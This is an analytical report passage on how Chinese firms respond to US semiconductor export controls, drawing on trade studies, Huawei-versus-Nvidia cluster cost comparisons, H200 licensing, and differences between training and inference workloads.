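*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the cleanest study of how buyers respond, though it concerns an older control. In June 2007 the United States began to require a licence for selling certain civilian goods to China if the seller knew, or should have known, that they were meant for military use. BIS had drafted a list of 77 products and then removed 18. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported a controlled product before 2007 with firms that had imported only removed ones.

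The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent of their earlier mean, and their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent. The value they bought from countries other than the United States did not rise over the following six years, even though the controlled goods included machine tools, jet engines, lasers and navigation instruments, many of which Japan and Europe make.

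The regression gives small and large importers equal weight, so the percentages describe a typical firm, not total trade. They also depend partly on the units used to record imports, because the formula has to express a firm's drop to zero imports as a percentage change. "Nearly all" and "about half" are safer summaries than the exact percentages.

The evidence that other suppliers did not replace lost American sales is weaker than the evidence that American sales fell. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, imports from other countries fell by more than half. When they used a synthetic comparison, weighting the unaffected firms to resemble the affected ones in the earlier period, imports from other countries rose by about half, but the margin of error included zero. The fall in the value of total imports was also no longer statistically significant.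 Imports from the United States fell steeply in all three versions.

When BIS chose the list, it considered military use first, then the size of US exports, then whether China could get the product from other countries. Products with many foreign suppliers were therefore more likely to come off the list, and the 59 that remained were probably harder to replace than the average import. The result is therefore a poor guide to trade in general, but it may be a better guide to accelerators, which the government also chose partly because China had few other sources.

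Sellers' caution also contributed to the collapse. The rule applied only to military uses, but many American exporters could not trace a customer's links to the army. They avoided any sale that might expose them to prosecution, so some of the lost trade was legal.

Finally, the 55 percent fall in imports considerably overstates the affected firms' loss of capability. Their sales fell by only 3.4 percent relative to the comparison firms, and their capital by 5.7 percent. Either the controlled goods were a small part of what these firms needed, or Chinese makers replaced some of them, and customs records don't include domestic purchases. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods did file many more patents in those technologies.

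### Chips and chipmaking machines since 2020

The recent controls cover both finished chips and the machines that make them, and trade in the two responded differently. Bonnet and colleagues study exports under 32 chip-industry product codes from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia between January 2017 and August 2024. Their estimates average over four rounds of US rules, from June 2020 to November 2023. Hayakawa's figures in the table below show the effect of the October 2022 rules alone.

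| Value of exports to China | Hayakawa, data to September 2023 | Bonnet and colleagues, data to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −64% (processors) | −22% to −36% |
| Chips from South Korea | −31% (memory) | No clear change |
| Chips from Taiwan | No clear change | −26% |
| Machines from the United States | −63% | No clear change |
| Machines from the Netherlands or EU | No clear change (Netherlands) | +139% (EU) |
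| Machines from Japan | No clear change | +65% |
| Machines from Singapore | Not estimated separately | +94% |

For chips, the studies agree that American sales fell and other countries' sales did not rise to replace them. Bonnet and colleagues find no significant change on average in other countries' chip exports to China. Their month-by-month estimates show a rise of about 16 percent in the month a rule took effect and a fall of about 36 percent ten months later. Chinese buyers seem to have found some extra chips abroad at first, then either lost that supply or needed less of it as Chinese factories expanded.

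The studies of machines seem to contradict each other, and for American machines much of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison. Hayakawa measures US sales to China against those of other countries, whose sales there were growing. Bonnet and colleagues measure US sales to China against US sales elsewhere. Both results could be correct, because an American firm can lose ground to its rivals in China while selling about as much there as before.

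Timing explains most of the difference over the Netherlands, home to ASML, the largest maker of the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. When Hayakawa estimates a separate effect for the months from April 2023, Dutch sales fall by 61 percent after October 2022 and then rise almost fourfold, to about 50 percent above their earlier level. The Dutch government had agreed to restrict exports from September 2023, and he suggests that Chinese customers rushed to buy before then. His data stop around the time the restriction began, whereas those of Bonnet and colleagues include another year of high sales.

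Averaged over all non-US exporters, machine exports to China rose by 66.2 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year over the earlier average. This is the strongest evidence of switching to third countries, but some of the increase may have other causes. China was building chip factories under a state program that predated the controls, so it would have wanted more machines anyway. When Bonnet and colleagues allow for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of related products, the increase shrinks to about 37 percent. They also find that American machines kept arriving, and if China lost few of them, most of the additional European and Japanese machines cannot have been replacements.

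Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) conclude in *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, a later version of the work, that unilateral controls "may redirect supply chains rather than constrain them". That conclusion fits the trade in machines but not their results for chips, where American exports fell and the other exporters, on average, did not make up the difference.

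### Who else makes the product, and whether allies join

Japan and the Netherlands make advanced chipmaking machines, and Singapore makes simpler ones. Japan introduced export controls in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September, but by then Chinese customers had had months to stock up. The controls also still allowed sales of some machines, and Chinese factories that could not buy ASML's best models reportedly bought more of the older ones.

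Accelerators have far fewer sources. Nvidia and AMD dominated the market when the controls began, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made Nvidia's leading chips. Advanced accelerators need chips made below ten nanometers, and as of 2019 only Taiwan and South Korea had factories that could make them. A designer in a third country would have had to use the same few factories.

The United States applies its controls to those factories through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or software. The rule's effect is visible in the trade of countries that never adopted the controls. South Korean memory exports to China fell by 39 percent after the United States tightened the rule in 2020. Taiwan is the only exporter for which Bonnet and colleagues find significant falls in both chips and machines. They attribute this to its close ties with the American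 chip industry, whose designs TSMC manufactures.

The third-country route has been nearly closed for accelerators. Its supply elasticity in Model B is close to zero, because the factories able to make a substitute are not allowed to sell it to China. Low sales through this route are weak evidence about σ, since Chinese developers might readily accept a Korean or European accelerator if someone could sell them one. The switch in machines still matters to them indirectly, because foreign machines help Chinese factories make more chips.

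Both sides of the debate over export controls also agree that allies matter. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that American suppliers lost sales and market value when the government restricted their Chinese customers. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, replying to Marco Macchiavelli, who worked on that research, argues that lost profit is the wrong test. It says a control has to block non-American sources too, because foreign rivals will otherwise take the sales and help China catch up. On that view, the rise in European and Japanese machine sales is a preventable failure of coordination. Critics of the controls can cite the same figures as evidence that unilateral rules mostly hurt American firms.

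Crosignani and colleagues also studied substitution without customs records. They matched the Chinese organizations on BIS's restricted lists with a commercial database of supplier relationships, which draws on company filings, presentations and news reports. The listed companies made up for lost American suppliers by forming relationships with Chinese ones. Revenues also rose at firms outside the United States that already supplied the listed companies and that the controls did not cover. ASML was again the leading example.

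The method measures relationships and revenue rather than quantities of goods, so it can show that buyers switched but not how much of the loss they recovered. Its coverage is also limited. Crosignani and colleagues could match 92 of the 732 Chinese organizations on the lists with American suppliers, and those 92 were presumably the larger and better documented organizations.

These lists apply to named buyers, so other companies in the same country can buy the chips instead. Hayakawa found no significant fall in American processor exports to China after the United States listed Huawei in 2019. One explanation he offers is that rival phone makers such as Xiaomi bought more chips as Huawei lost sales. The October 2022 rules covered uses across the whole country, and American exports fell sharply. An elasticity estimated from a ban on one company would therefore overstate China's ability to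 cope with a national ban.

### Where trade data mislead

Customs officers classify goods with international six-digit codes, and no code contains only AI accelerators. The code for processors also covers the chips in laptops and cars. Suppose accelerators make up a fifth of imports under a code and a ban stops all accelerator imports. Recorded imports then fall by only 20 percent, or by less if buyers switch to permitted chips under the same code. The estimated 21.6 percent fall in US chip exports is therefore compatible with a complete halt in accelerator exports. Hayakawa points out that mixing products under one code biases his estimates toward zero.

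The mismatch affects the 2007 study too. Liu and colleagues had to translate the government's control categories into customs codes, and their list of "controlled" products includes the codes for laptops, headphones and electric lamps, although very few headphones needed a licence. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026) avoids the translation by using American export records that include the control categories. But these records cover only exports from the United States, so they leave out the foreign suppliers a buyer might switch to.

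Armington's assumption distinguishes goods by country of origin, but Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made in Taiwan. Hayakawa found that after the United States restricted the A100 and H100 in August 2022, the quantity of goods Taiwan exported to China under the code he uses for GPUs rose by about 40 percent. He attributes this to the A800 and H800, the modified chips that Nvidia could still sell. If he is right, Chinese buyers stayed with Nvidia, although in the trade data they appear to have switched from an American supplier to a Taiwanese one. The code also covers other computer parts, so the 40 percent is only a rough indication of the rise in GPU exports.

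When a ban removes the best products, the average price of what remains can fall even if no product gets cheaper. After the United States listed SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, the average price of American machines sold to China fell by 44 percent while the quantity rose by 88 percent. Hayakawa reads this as a shift toward simpler machines, probably with some stockpiling. An analyst who mistook this change in quality for a discount would calculate a σ of about 1.1.

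Buyers' finances may also provide information on the missing price, since a firm that pays more for worse inputs should earn less. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) use company accounts to study this in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, and note that there is still little evidence.

Buyers who expect a control stockpile chips, which raises imports before the rule and lowers them afterward. Suppose a developer normally buys 100 chips a month, and a control would permanently cut that to 60. With three months' warning, it buys 200 a month instead, then uses up the extra 300 by buying 30 a month rather than 60 for the next ten months. Comparing average monthly purchases in the three months before the control and the ten months after gives a fall of 85 percent, when the true effect is 40 percent.

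The opposite error arises for a country that has not yet imposed its own control. Its sales rise as buyers hurry to purchase before it does, and an analyst may mistake the rush for a lasting switch. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that machine exports from third countries rose by 28 percent after the October 2022 rules and by 74 percent after those of November 2023. They think fear of further restrictions from other Western governments partly explains the larger figure. But the increase started small and grew stronger after about eight months, which is more typical of buyers changing suppliers than of a single rush. Only data from several years after the last rule would show how much of the increase persists.

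**Comparison groups.** The trade used for comparison must be unaffected by the control, and often it isn't. After the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014, the affected firms also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries, according to Basker and Kamal. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers also dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list, probably for fear that they would resell the goods. Using such customers as the comparison group would make the control's effect look smaller than it was.

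**Smuggling and rerouting.** A smuggled chip may appear in trade records as another product, as another country's import, or not at all. The records then overstate how far the buyer shifts to other chips for a given rise in the price of controlled ones, so an estimate of σ based on legal trade is too high. Bonnet and colleagues looked for rerouting through Southeast Asia and found no significant change in American chip exports to the region. Other countries' exports of chipmaking machines to the region rose by roughly half as much as their exports to China. They caution that this does not prove illegal trade, since they did not track the machines any further. Their test of American exports would also miss accelerators shipped from Taiwan to Southeast Asia without passing through the United States.

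Comparing one country's export records with its partner's import records can expose some of this traffic. The two rarely agree even for legal trade, because import figures usually include freight and insurance, and Hong Kong's traders add a markup to goods they pass on. More than 90 percent of the American goods that Hong Kong re-exports go to mainland China, so Hayakawa, like Bonnet and colleagues, counts Hong Kong as part of China. This is sensible for most goods and years, but it would count the H200s held up in Hong Kong in November 2026 as compute that had reached Chinese developers.

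Hayakawa's fixed effects can absorb a change in China's demand for processors from all suppliers, or a general deterioration in US–China trade. They cannot absorb an instruction from Beijing to avoid American processors, because it would affect the same product, seller and buyer as a US control, often at the same time. The regression would count the whole fall in Chinese purchases of American processors as an effect of the US control, and an estimate of σ based on it would be too high.

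An analyst can separate the two influences only when one government changes its policy and the other does not. The years studied by Hayakawa and by Bonnet and colleagues predate most of this pressure, so it probably affects their estimates little, but it is a serious problem for any estimate that uses data from 2025 onward.

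## Weaker chips and more of them: trading quality for quantity

A developer limited to Chinese chips or permitted American ones needs more units to do the same work. An analyst can estimate the price wedge without customs records by working out how many more units the developer needs and at what price.

### How many weaker chips replace one

The simplest method is to divide one chip's arithmetic speed by the other's. Tom's Hardware, in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, compares Huawei's Ascend 910C with the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems. On arithmetic alone, it takes 3.2 Ascends to match one Blackwell. Other specifications give smaller ratios:

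| Specification of one chip | Blackwell | Ascend 910C | Ascends per Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 2,500 | 780 | 3.2 |
| Memory size (gigabytes) | 192 | 128 | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 8.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Links inside the system (gigabits a second) | 7,200 | 2,800 | 2.6 |
| Links between systems (gigabits a second) | 400 | 400 | 1.0 |

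Memory size determines how much of a model fits on one chip, and memory bandwidth determines how fast the chip can read it. The links between chips also matter because a large model runs on many chips that have to keep exchanging results.

A Blackwell's speed advantage over an Ascend depends on whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits the task. In the time it takes to read one byte from memory, a Blackwell can do about 310 operations and an Ascend about 240. If a task needs more than 310 operations per byte, arithmetic limits both chips and the Blackwell is 3.2 times as fast. If it needs fewer than 240, memory bandwidth limits both and the Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast. Training tends to be limited by arithmetic and inference by memory bandwidth.

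The gap between the two ratios tends to widen with time. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data center GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years, but their memory bandwidth only about every 3.3 years. At those rates, matching a new chip takes about 4.3 three-year-old chips by arithmetic but only 1.9 by memory bandwidth. The US thresholds use arithmetic, so they overstate how much a control hinders a developer whose work depends on memory bandwidth. The same trend makes a fixed threshold stricter every year. If the best permitted chip never improves, the number needed to match Nvidia's best doubles every 1.43 years by arithmetic.

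### What large clusters lose

These ratios assume that chips work as well in a crowd as alone. In practice each chip spends more time waiting for the others as the cluster grows. Suppose every doubling of the number of chips lowers the output of each chip by 5 percent. If the denied chip is R times as fast as the permitted one, the developer needs n permitted chips for each denied one, where

n × 0.95^(log₂ n) = R

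For the Ascend, R is 3.2 and n is 3.5. For the H20, R was 23.6 against the best American chip of 2025, and n is 30. If the loss is 10 percent per doubling, n rises to 3.9 for the Ascend and 42 for the H20. Networking losses therefore hurt buyers of very weak chips most, because they have to add the most units.

Failures have a similar effect. A training run usually keeps all its chips in step, so one broken chip or cable stops the run, which then restarts from its last saved copy. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cabling, fails once in 50,000 hours on average, and each failure sets the run back 15 minutes. A cluster of 7,200 chips then stops about every 7 hours and loses 3.5 percent of its time, while a cluster of 23,040 stops about every 2 hours and loses 10 percent.

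### CloudMatrix 384 against the GB200 NVL72

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the best-known attempt to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It joins 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system that fills 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwells in a single rack. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) write in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that having five times as many chips more than makes up for each being a third as fast as a Blackwell.

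According to Tom's Hardware, the Huawei system performs 300 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) of 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 180 for Nvidia's. It also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. But it draws 559 kilowatts to Nvidia's 145 and uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation.

Nvidia lists 360 petaflops for the same rack because it counts sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros but works only when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Comparing that figure with Huawei's 300 petaflops would wrongly rank the Nvidia rack ahead.

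Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, gives the price of a CloudMatrix 384 as 8 million dollars in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* (2026). Nvidia publishes no price for its rack, so the 3 million dollars used here is an assumption. If both systems run for four years on electricity at 56 dollars per megawatt-hour, which Tom's Hardware reports for some Chinese regions in 2025, the electricity costs about 1.1 million dollars for the Huawei system and 0.3 million for the Nvidia rack.

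Suppose a developer wanted 100 Nvidia racks, or 18,000 petaflops, but has to get the same effective compute from Huawei. The table counts the Nvidia cluster's losses as zero and adds losses for the Huawei cluster's extra chips.

| | Nvidia | Huawei, no extra losses | Huawei, 5% per doubling | Huawei, 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 100 | 60 | 66 | 74 |
| Chips | 7,200 | 23,040 | 25,344 | 28,416 |
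| Power (megawatts) | 14.5 | 33.5 | 36.9 | 41.4 |
| Hardware and electricity (million dollars) | 328 | 546 | 600 | 673 |
| Cost per effective petaflop (dollars) | 18,200 | 30,300 | 33,400 | 37,400 |

So effective compute costs between 1.7 and 2.1 times as much from Huawei. The failure rates in the earlier example would add about another 8 percent. The 10 percent column probably overstates the losses, since the developer has fewer Huawei systems to connect than Nvidia racks, and each Ascend's external link is as fast as a Blackwell's. Losses inside a CloudMatrix seem small. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that bandwidth between servers in the system is within 3 percent of bandwidth inside a single server.

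The assumed Nvidia price matters more than any of this. At 4 million dollars a rack, the range falls to between 1.3 and 1.6 times. Power matters much less to the bill. Even at the 2022 Chinese electricity price of about 91 dollars, the ratio without extra losses rises only from 1.66 to 1.70.

This calculation also gives an estimate of about 5 to 7 for σ, because in Model A, with 95 percent of spending on controlled chips, a ban raises costs by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 at those values. The estimate is at or above the 5 that Bonnet and colleagues borrowed from other manufactured goods. It is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that Chinese software gets as much out of each petaflop as Nvidia's does, and that Huawei will sell any quantity at $8 million a system.

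The evidence on software is encouraging for Huawei but narrow. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that Ascends running DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, produced more text per unit of arithmetic than published set-ups using Nvidia's H100 and H800. This took a good deal of engineering, including writing optimized versions of the chip's basic operations and placing one of the model's specialized parts on each half of an Ascend. The Ascend lacks the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek uses, so the team converted the model to 8-bit integers and found comparable accuracy on 16 benchmarks.

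The system's builders ran these tests themselves. The tests covered only inference, and the Nvidia chips in the comparison were a generation older than the GB200. Performance also depended heavily on how quickly users needed an answer. When the team cut the time allowed for each token (a fragment of a word) from 50 milliseconds to 15, output per chip fell from 1,943 tokens a second to 538.

Porting software is largely a fixed cost, so it weighs most on small buyers. If moving to Ascend costs a developer 20 million dollars in engineers' time, that adds 4 percent to the hardware bill for 60 systems at 8 million dollars each, but more than doubles the bill for two. The same chip is then a close substitute for Alibaba and a poor one for a start-up, which would also have to raise the money for at least one system. Huawei is trying to lower the cost of porting. It has published the source code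 of CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, and CANN supports PyTorch, the framework in which most AI developers write their models, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026*.

Huawei's price may also be a poor measure of what its compute is worth to buyers. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking about 900,000 dollars for a server with eight H200s, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is about 114,000 dollars per petaflop, compared with 26,700 for a CloudMatrix, before electricity. Buyers may not pay the asking price, but few sellers would ask four times as much if buyers could easily get the same useful work from Huawei. Either the Ascends do much less useful work than their specifications suggest, or Huawei is rationing them. There is good evidence for rationing. The Straits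 Times reports that SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

The quality gap looks wider in the next generation. Huawei's Atlas 950 joins up to 8,192 chips and performs 16 exaflops at low precision. TechRadar's *The battle of the SuperPods* (2026) compares this with 28.8 exaflops of 4-bit arithmetic from 576 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Matching them would take about 14,700 of Huawei's chips, or about 26 for each Rubin. These are the makers' peak figures, and ratios at 4 bits and 16 bits are not directly comparable. Still, if 26 is even roughly right, a developer needs large numbers of Huawei chips to match a modest Nvidia cluster.

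### The weaker chips Washington allowed

American chip exports to China also provide evidence of buyers trading down. Nvidia reduced a different aspect of performance at each step. The H800 lost only link speed, so it could replace an H100 one for one in work that needed little communication between chips. Its successor, the H20, lost most of the arithmetic speed but has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the usual H100.

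In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and sales stopped. Washington relented that summer, but by then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip.

Nvidia's next attempt was a workstation card, the RTX 6000D, which it launched in mid-2025. Large Chinese companies showed little interest because they thought it expensive for what it did and hoped that Washington would soon allow something better, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). But a year later, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, which perform about as well as the RTX 6000D, at about $11,400 each, mainly for inference. By then, the RTX 6000D's price in China had doubled.

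The quality of the card had hardly changed, but buyers no longer expected better chips, and compute had become scarcer. Measured willingness to trade down would have risen from almost none in 2025 to a great deal in October 2026. The size of the later orders is not a reliable measure of demand, because Nvidia had told partners that they might receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they requested, which gave buyers a reason to ask for more than they needed.

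### Why so few H200s arrived

According to Financial Express, the January 2026 rule that allowed H200 exports to China case by case also set conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, exports could not use up production capacity that those customers needed, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Chinese buyers also had to follow procedures for screening their customers.

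Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US government licensed nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* (2026). If all of them matched the H200, they could do as much arithmetic as about 6 million H20s, roughly three times the stock of H20s and similar chips that CSIS projected for the end of 2025.

Very few H200s reached China at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). When deliveries began in August, most of each company's licensed allowance of up to about 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips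 each, and 600,000 were still in Hong Kong.

CNA attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favor Chinese chips for inference. The companies wanted more H200s. The price of an H200 server on the unofficial market had roughly tripled in a year, which would be unlikely if buyers preferred Huawei's chips.

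The delay could greatly distort an estimate of σ. Suppose a company would buy 100 H200s and 100 equally powerful Chinese chips if there were no restrictions. Washington adds a 25 percent surcharge, and Beijing lets in only 10 of the H200s. If the company still buys 100 Chinese chips, the ratio of Chinese to American chips rises from 1 to 10. An analyst who attributed the whole change to the surcharge would calculate a σ of about 10, even though Beijing's limit kept the company from choosing how to respond to the price. In Model A, that mistake would make a total ban look cheap.

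Nvidia's accounts can mislead in the opposite direction. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to Chinese customers in the quarter to October 25, but a recorded sale does not mean the chips entered the mainland. To learn about buyers' preferences from this episode, an analyst would need the buyers' requests to Beijing for import permission and the prices they were willing to pay.

### Do weaker chips suffice?

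The case that they do was the thesis of Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 and that did as well as leading open models on several tests. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20s. Gupta and colleagues described how software made up for the weaker hardware:

- The model used a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the model work on each piece of text.
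- Tencent stored numbers in a shorter format, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast on some chips.
- It split the model across many GPUs with a public software library and let them read one another's memory directly.

They expected the cycle to continue, with Nvidia designing a chip just below the threshold each time Washington tightened it, and Chinese developers learning to use that chip. They suggested that Washington instead measure which dangerous tasks a developer could carry out on restricted hardware.

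The H20's memory strengthens the case for using it in place of the H100. *Whack-a-Chip* points out that memory is often the tightest limit on training a large model, since splitting a model over more chips adds communication. The paper puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but the H20's TPP is only about 15 percent of the H100's. The first figure implies that 1.3 H20s replace an H100, and the second implies nearly seven. For work that depends partly on memory, the right number lies somewhere between, and the case for substitution is much weaker if it is close to seven.

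Gupta and colleagues also tried to identify the hardware from Tencent's published training code. The code used a communication library that runs only on Nvidia GPUs, a number format that only newer Nvidia GPUs support, and a feature that Nvidia reserves for data center chips. The H20 meets all three requirements, but so do the A100 and H100, which Tencent had used for other projects. The claim that Hunyuan-Large was trained on H20s therefore depends on Tencent's own statement.

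Even taken at face value, the example shows only that a good model can be trained on H20s. Gupta and colleagues do not report how many H20s Tencent used, for how long, or what the same run would have required on H100s. Most of the techniques they describe also help developers with better chips. If a new method doubles the output of every GPU, a Chinese developer can train a better model, but so can its American rival, and the number of H20s needed to replace an H100 stays the same. A method makes the two chips closer substitutes only if it helps the H20 more than the H100.

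As predicted, Nvidia kept designing chips below the export-control threshold. But in The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, an analyst at the research firm Omdia says Chinese companies were "still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models" in late 2026. The companies took legal and commercial risks to get those chips, and they would have had little reason to if H20s and Ascends had worked nearly as well. DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips, which would be a harder test of substitution than Hunyuan-Large was.

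The main reply to *Whack-a-Chip* is that a developer who needs several weaker chips to replace each denied one also needs several times the silicon, memory and electricity. Electricity is probably the least serious limit in China. Patel and colleagues note that since 2011 the country has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid, and conclude that it is short of silicon, not power.

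Memory is a harder limit. Each Ascend 910C carries eight stacks of HBM, so matching the arithmetic throughput of one Nvidia rack takes about 230 Ascends and 1,850 stacks. Chinese factories could not yet make HBM reliably when Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025, but Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks. That was enough for about 1.6 million Ascends, which would match the throughput of some 500,000 Blackwells. Patel and colleagues also describe a way around the export ban on raw HBM. A Taiwanese firm mounted Samsung memory beside a cheap, slow processor that served only to make the package legal to export. Chinese companies could then melt the solder and remove the memory.

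Wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips, limit both Huawei and Nvidia. Each Ascend 910C contains two pieces of processor silicon, so replacing an Nvidia rack takes about 460 such pieces. Huawei had got most of its supply from TSMC through another company, which led to a reported $1 billion fine for TSMC. Nvidia has plenty of wafers but better uses for them. It expects to give much of its TSMC capacity to Rubin from 2027, according to The Indian Express, and says it can make no more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s that year for the whole world, though Chinese customers have already ordered more than 6 million.

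## Training and inference: why one elasticity is not enough

Huawei's chips replace Nvidia's more easily in some workloads than in others. Matching one Blackwell takes about 3.2 Ascend 910Cs when arithmetic speed limits performance and 2.5 when memory bandwidth does. Training and inference also differ in how much the chips must communicate, how much software a developer has to rewrite and how much a fault disrupts the work. An export control can therefore severely limit a developer's training while barely affecting its inference, a difference that a single elasticity of substitution can't capture.

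### What each workload needs

In each step of training, the chips run a batch of text through the model, calculate how to adjust its parameters (its internal numbers), and combine their adjustments before the next step starts. They also exchange partial results within a step.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a CloudMatrix 384, a Chinese cluster of Ascend chips. At first, communication took up 52 percent of the chips' working time, and training used only 11.7 percent of the cluster's peak arithmetic. The engineers changed how the chips divided the work and rewrote the slowest code, which raised utilization to 34.2 percent. Assuming Blackwells would have reached 40 percent on the same job, replacing one took about 11 Ascends before the tuning and 3.7 after it. An estimate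 based only on a developer's first attempt would therefore badly understate how well Ascends can substitute for Blackwells in training.

Inference has two main stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the user's whole request at once, which mostly takes arithmetic. In the second, decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time and read from memory for every token, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Huawei sells different chips for the two stages. The Ascend 950PR, for prefill, reads 1.6 terabytes a second from memory, and the 950DT, for decoding and training, reads 4, according to the Russian site ixbt.com's *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). DeepSeek runs the stages on separate groups of chips, as *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes, so it can add chips to whichever stage needs more.

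### Why inference should be easier to move

A chatbot can answer each request independently, so an operator with 1,000 Blackwells and 1,000 Ascends can split the requests between them. For work limited by arithmetic speed, the combined output is about that of 1,310 Blackwells. If the same 2,000 chips share one training run and each does an equal part of every step, the Blackwells spend most of their time waiting for the Ascends. The cluster then performs like 2,000 Ascends, or 625 Blackwells, so the developer would get more from the 1,000 Blackwells alone. Engineers could give the Ascends smaller parts, but they would have to make two companies' communication software work together at every step.

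In a CES function, σ is very large for inference, because the capacities of different chips nearly add up. Within a single training run, σ is near zero. A developer can still assign whole runs to different chips, so σ for training overall lies between these values and depends on whether the weaker chips can finish a run of the size the developer needs.

Slow links also matter less when a copy of the model fits inside one system. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, calculates that when several chips share the model's experts, V4-Pro needs 6,144 arithmetic operations for every byte the chips send. A chip that can do fewer operations than that in the time it takes to send a byte gains nothing from faster links. At 16-bit speeds, an Ascend inside a CloudMatrix can do about 2,200 operations in that time, and a Blackwell inside its rack about 2,800. Both would still be under 6,144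 if 8-bit arithmetic doubled their speed. Between systems, the figures are 15,600 for the Ascend and 50,000 for the Blackwell, so link speed limits a training run that spans many systems on either chip.

Training also needs more software. In the Shenzhen project, the code that calculates adjustments for V4's attention mechanism took 17 percent of the computing time while the chips' arithmetic units sat mostly idle. Inference never runs that code. A fault also does less damage in inference, because it interrupts a few answers rather than a whole run.

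Moving inference to another chip still takes work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, on a server with 16 Ascends. Yu had to patch Huawei's version of the serving software in twelve places, turn off several features that speed it up, and set up automatic restarts for chip failures. A version of the model that also reads images then scored at least as well as a reference copy on two tests. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, Huang (2026) moved the text model to AMD's older MI250 chips and got up to 1,327 tokens a second with 64 simultaneous requests. Neither paper compares its cost per token with Nvidia's, so they are better evidence that switching is possible than that it is cheap.

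### Where the difference narrows

A very large model has to be split across several chips, which must exchange data for every token. At 4 bits per parameter, V4-Pro takes up 800 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least seven chips with 128 gigabytes each, plus memory for the users' conversations. The larger of Yu's two models needed all 16 chips, but Yu's software could split a layer over no more than eight. Yu had to divide the model in a second way that Huawei's programmers had barely tested, and one bug silently corrupted the output. In *From Chips to LLMs*, Kumar and Sahu estimate that chips running a large model can lose up to 50 percent of their time to communication.

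Chip makers respond with bigger systems. The Chinese company Alibaba links 128 of its own chips in one rack. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that this system runs models with more than 2 trillion parameters and that only a handful of companies can do this (The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*). Buyers running such models have to choose among the few suppliers of large linked systems, so σ is lower than for small models.

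A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token has to wait for the one before. More chips let an operator serve more people but do little to speed up one answer. Writing 50,000 tokens takes 42 minutes at 50 milliseconds a token and 12.5 minutes at 15 milliseconds, but in the CloudMatrix tests the faster setting cut each chip's output by almost three-quarters. The choice of chip also matters more for long reasoning. Matching a Blackwell's memory bandwidth takes two 950DTs or five 950PRs.

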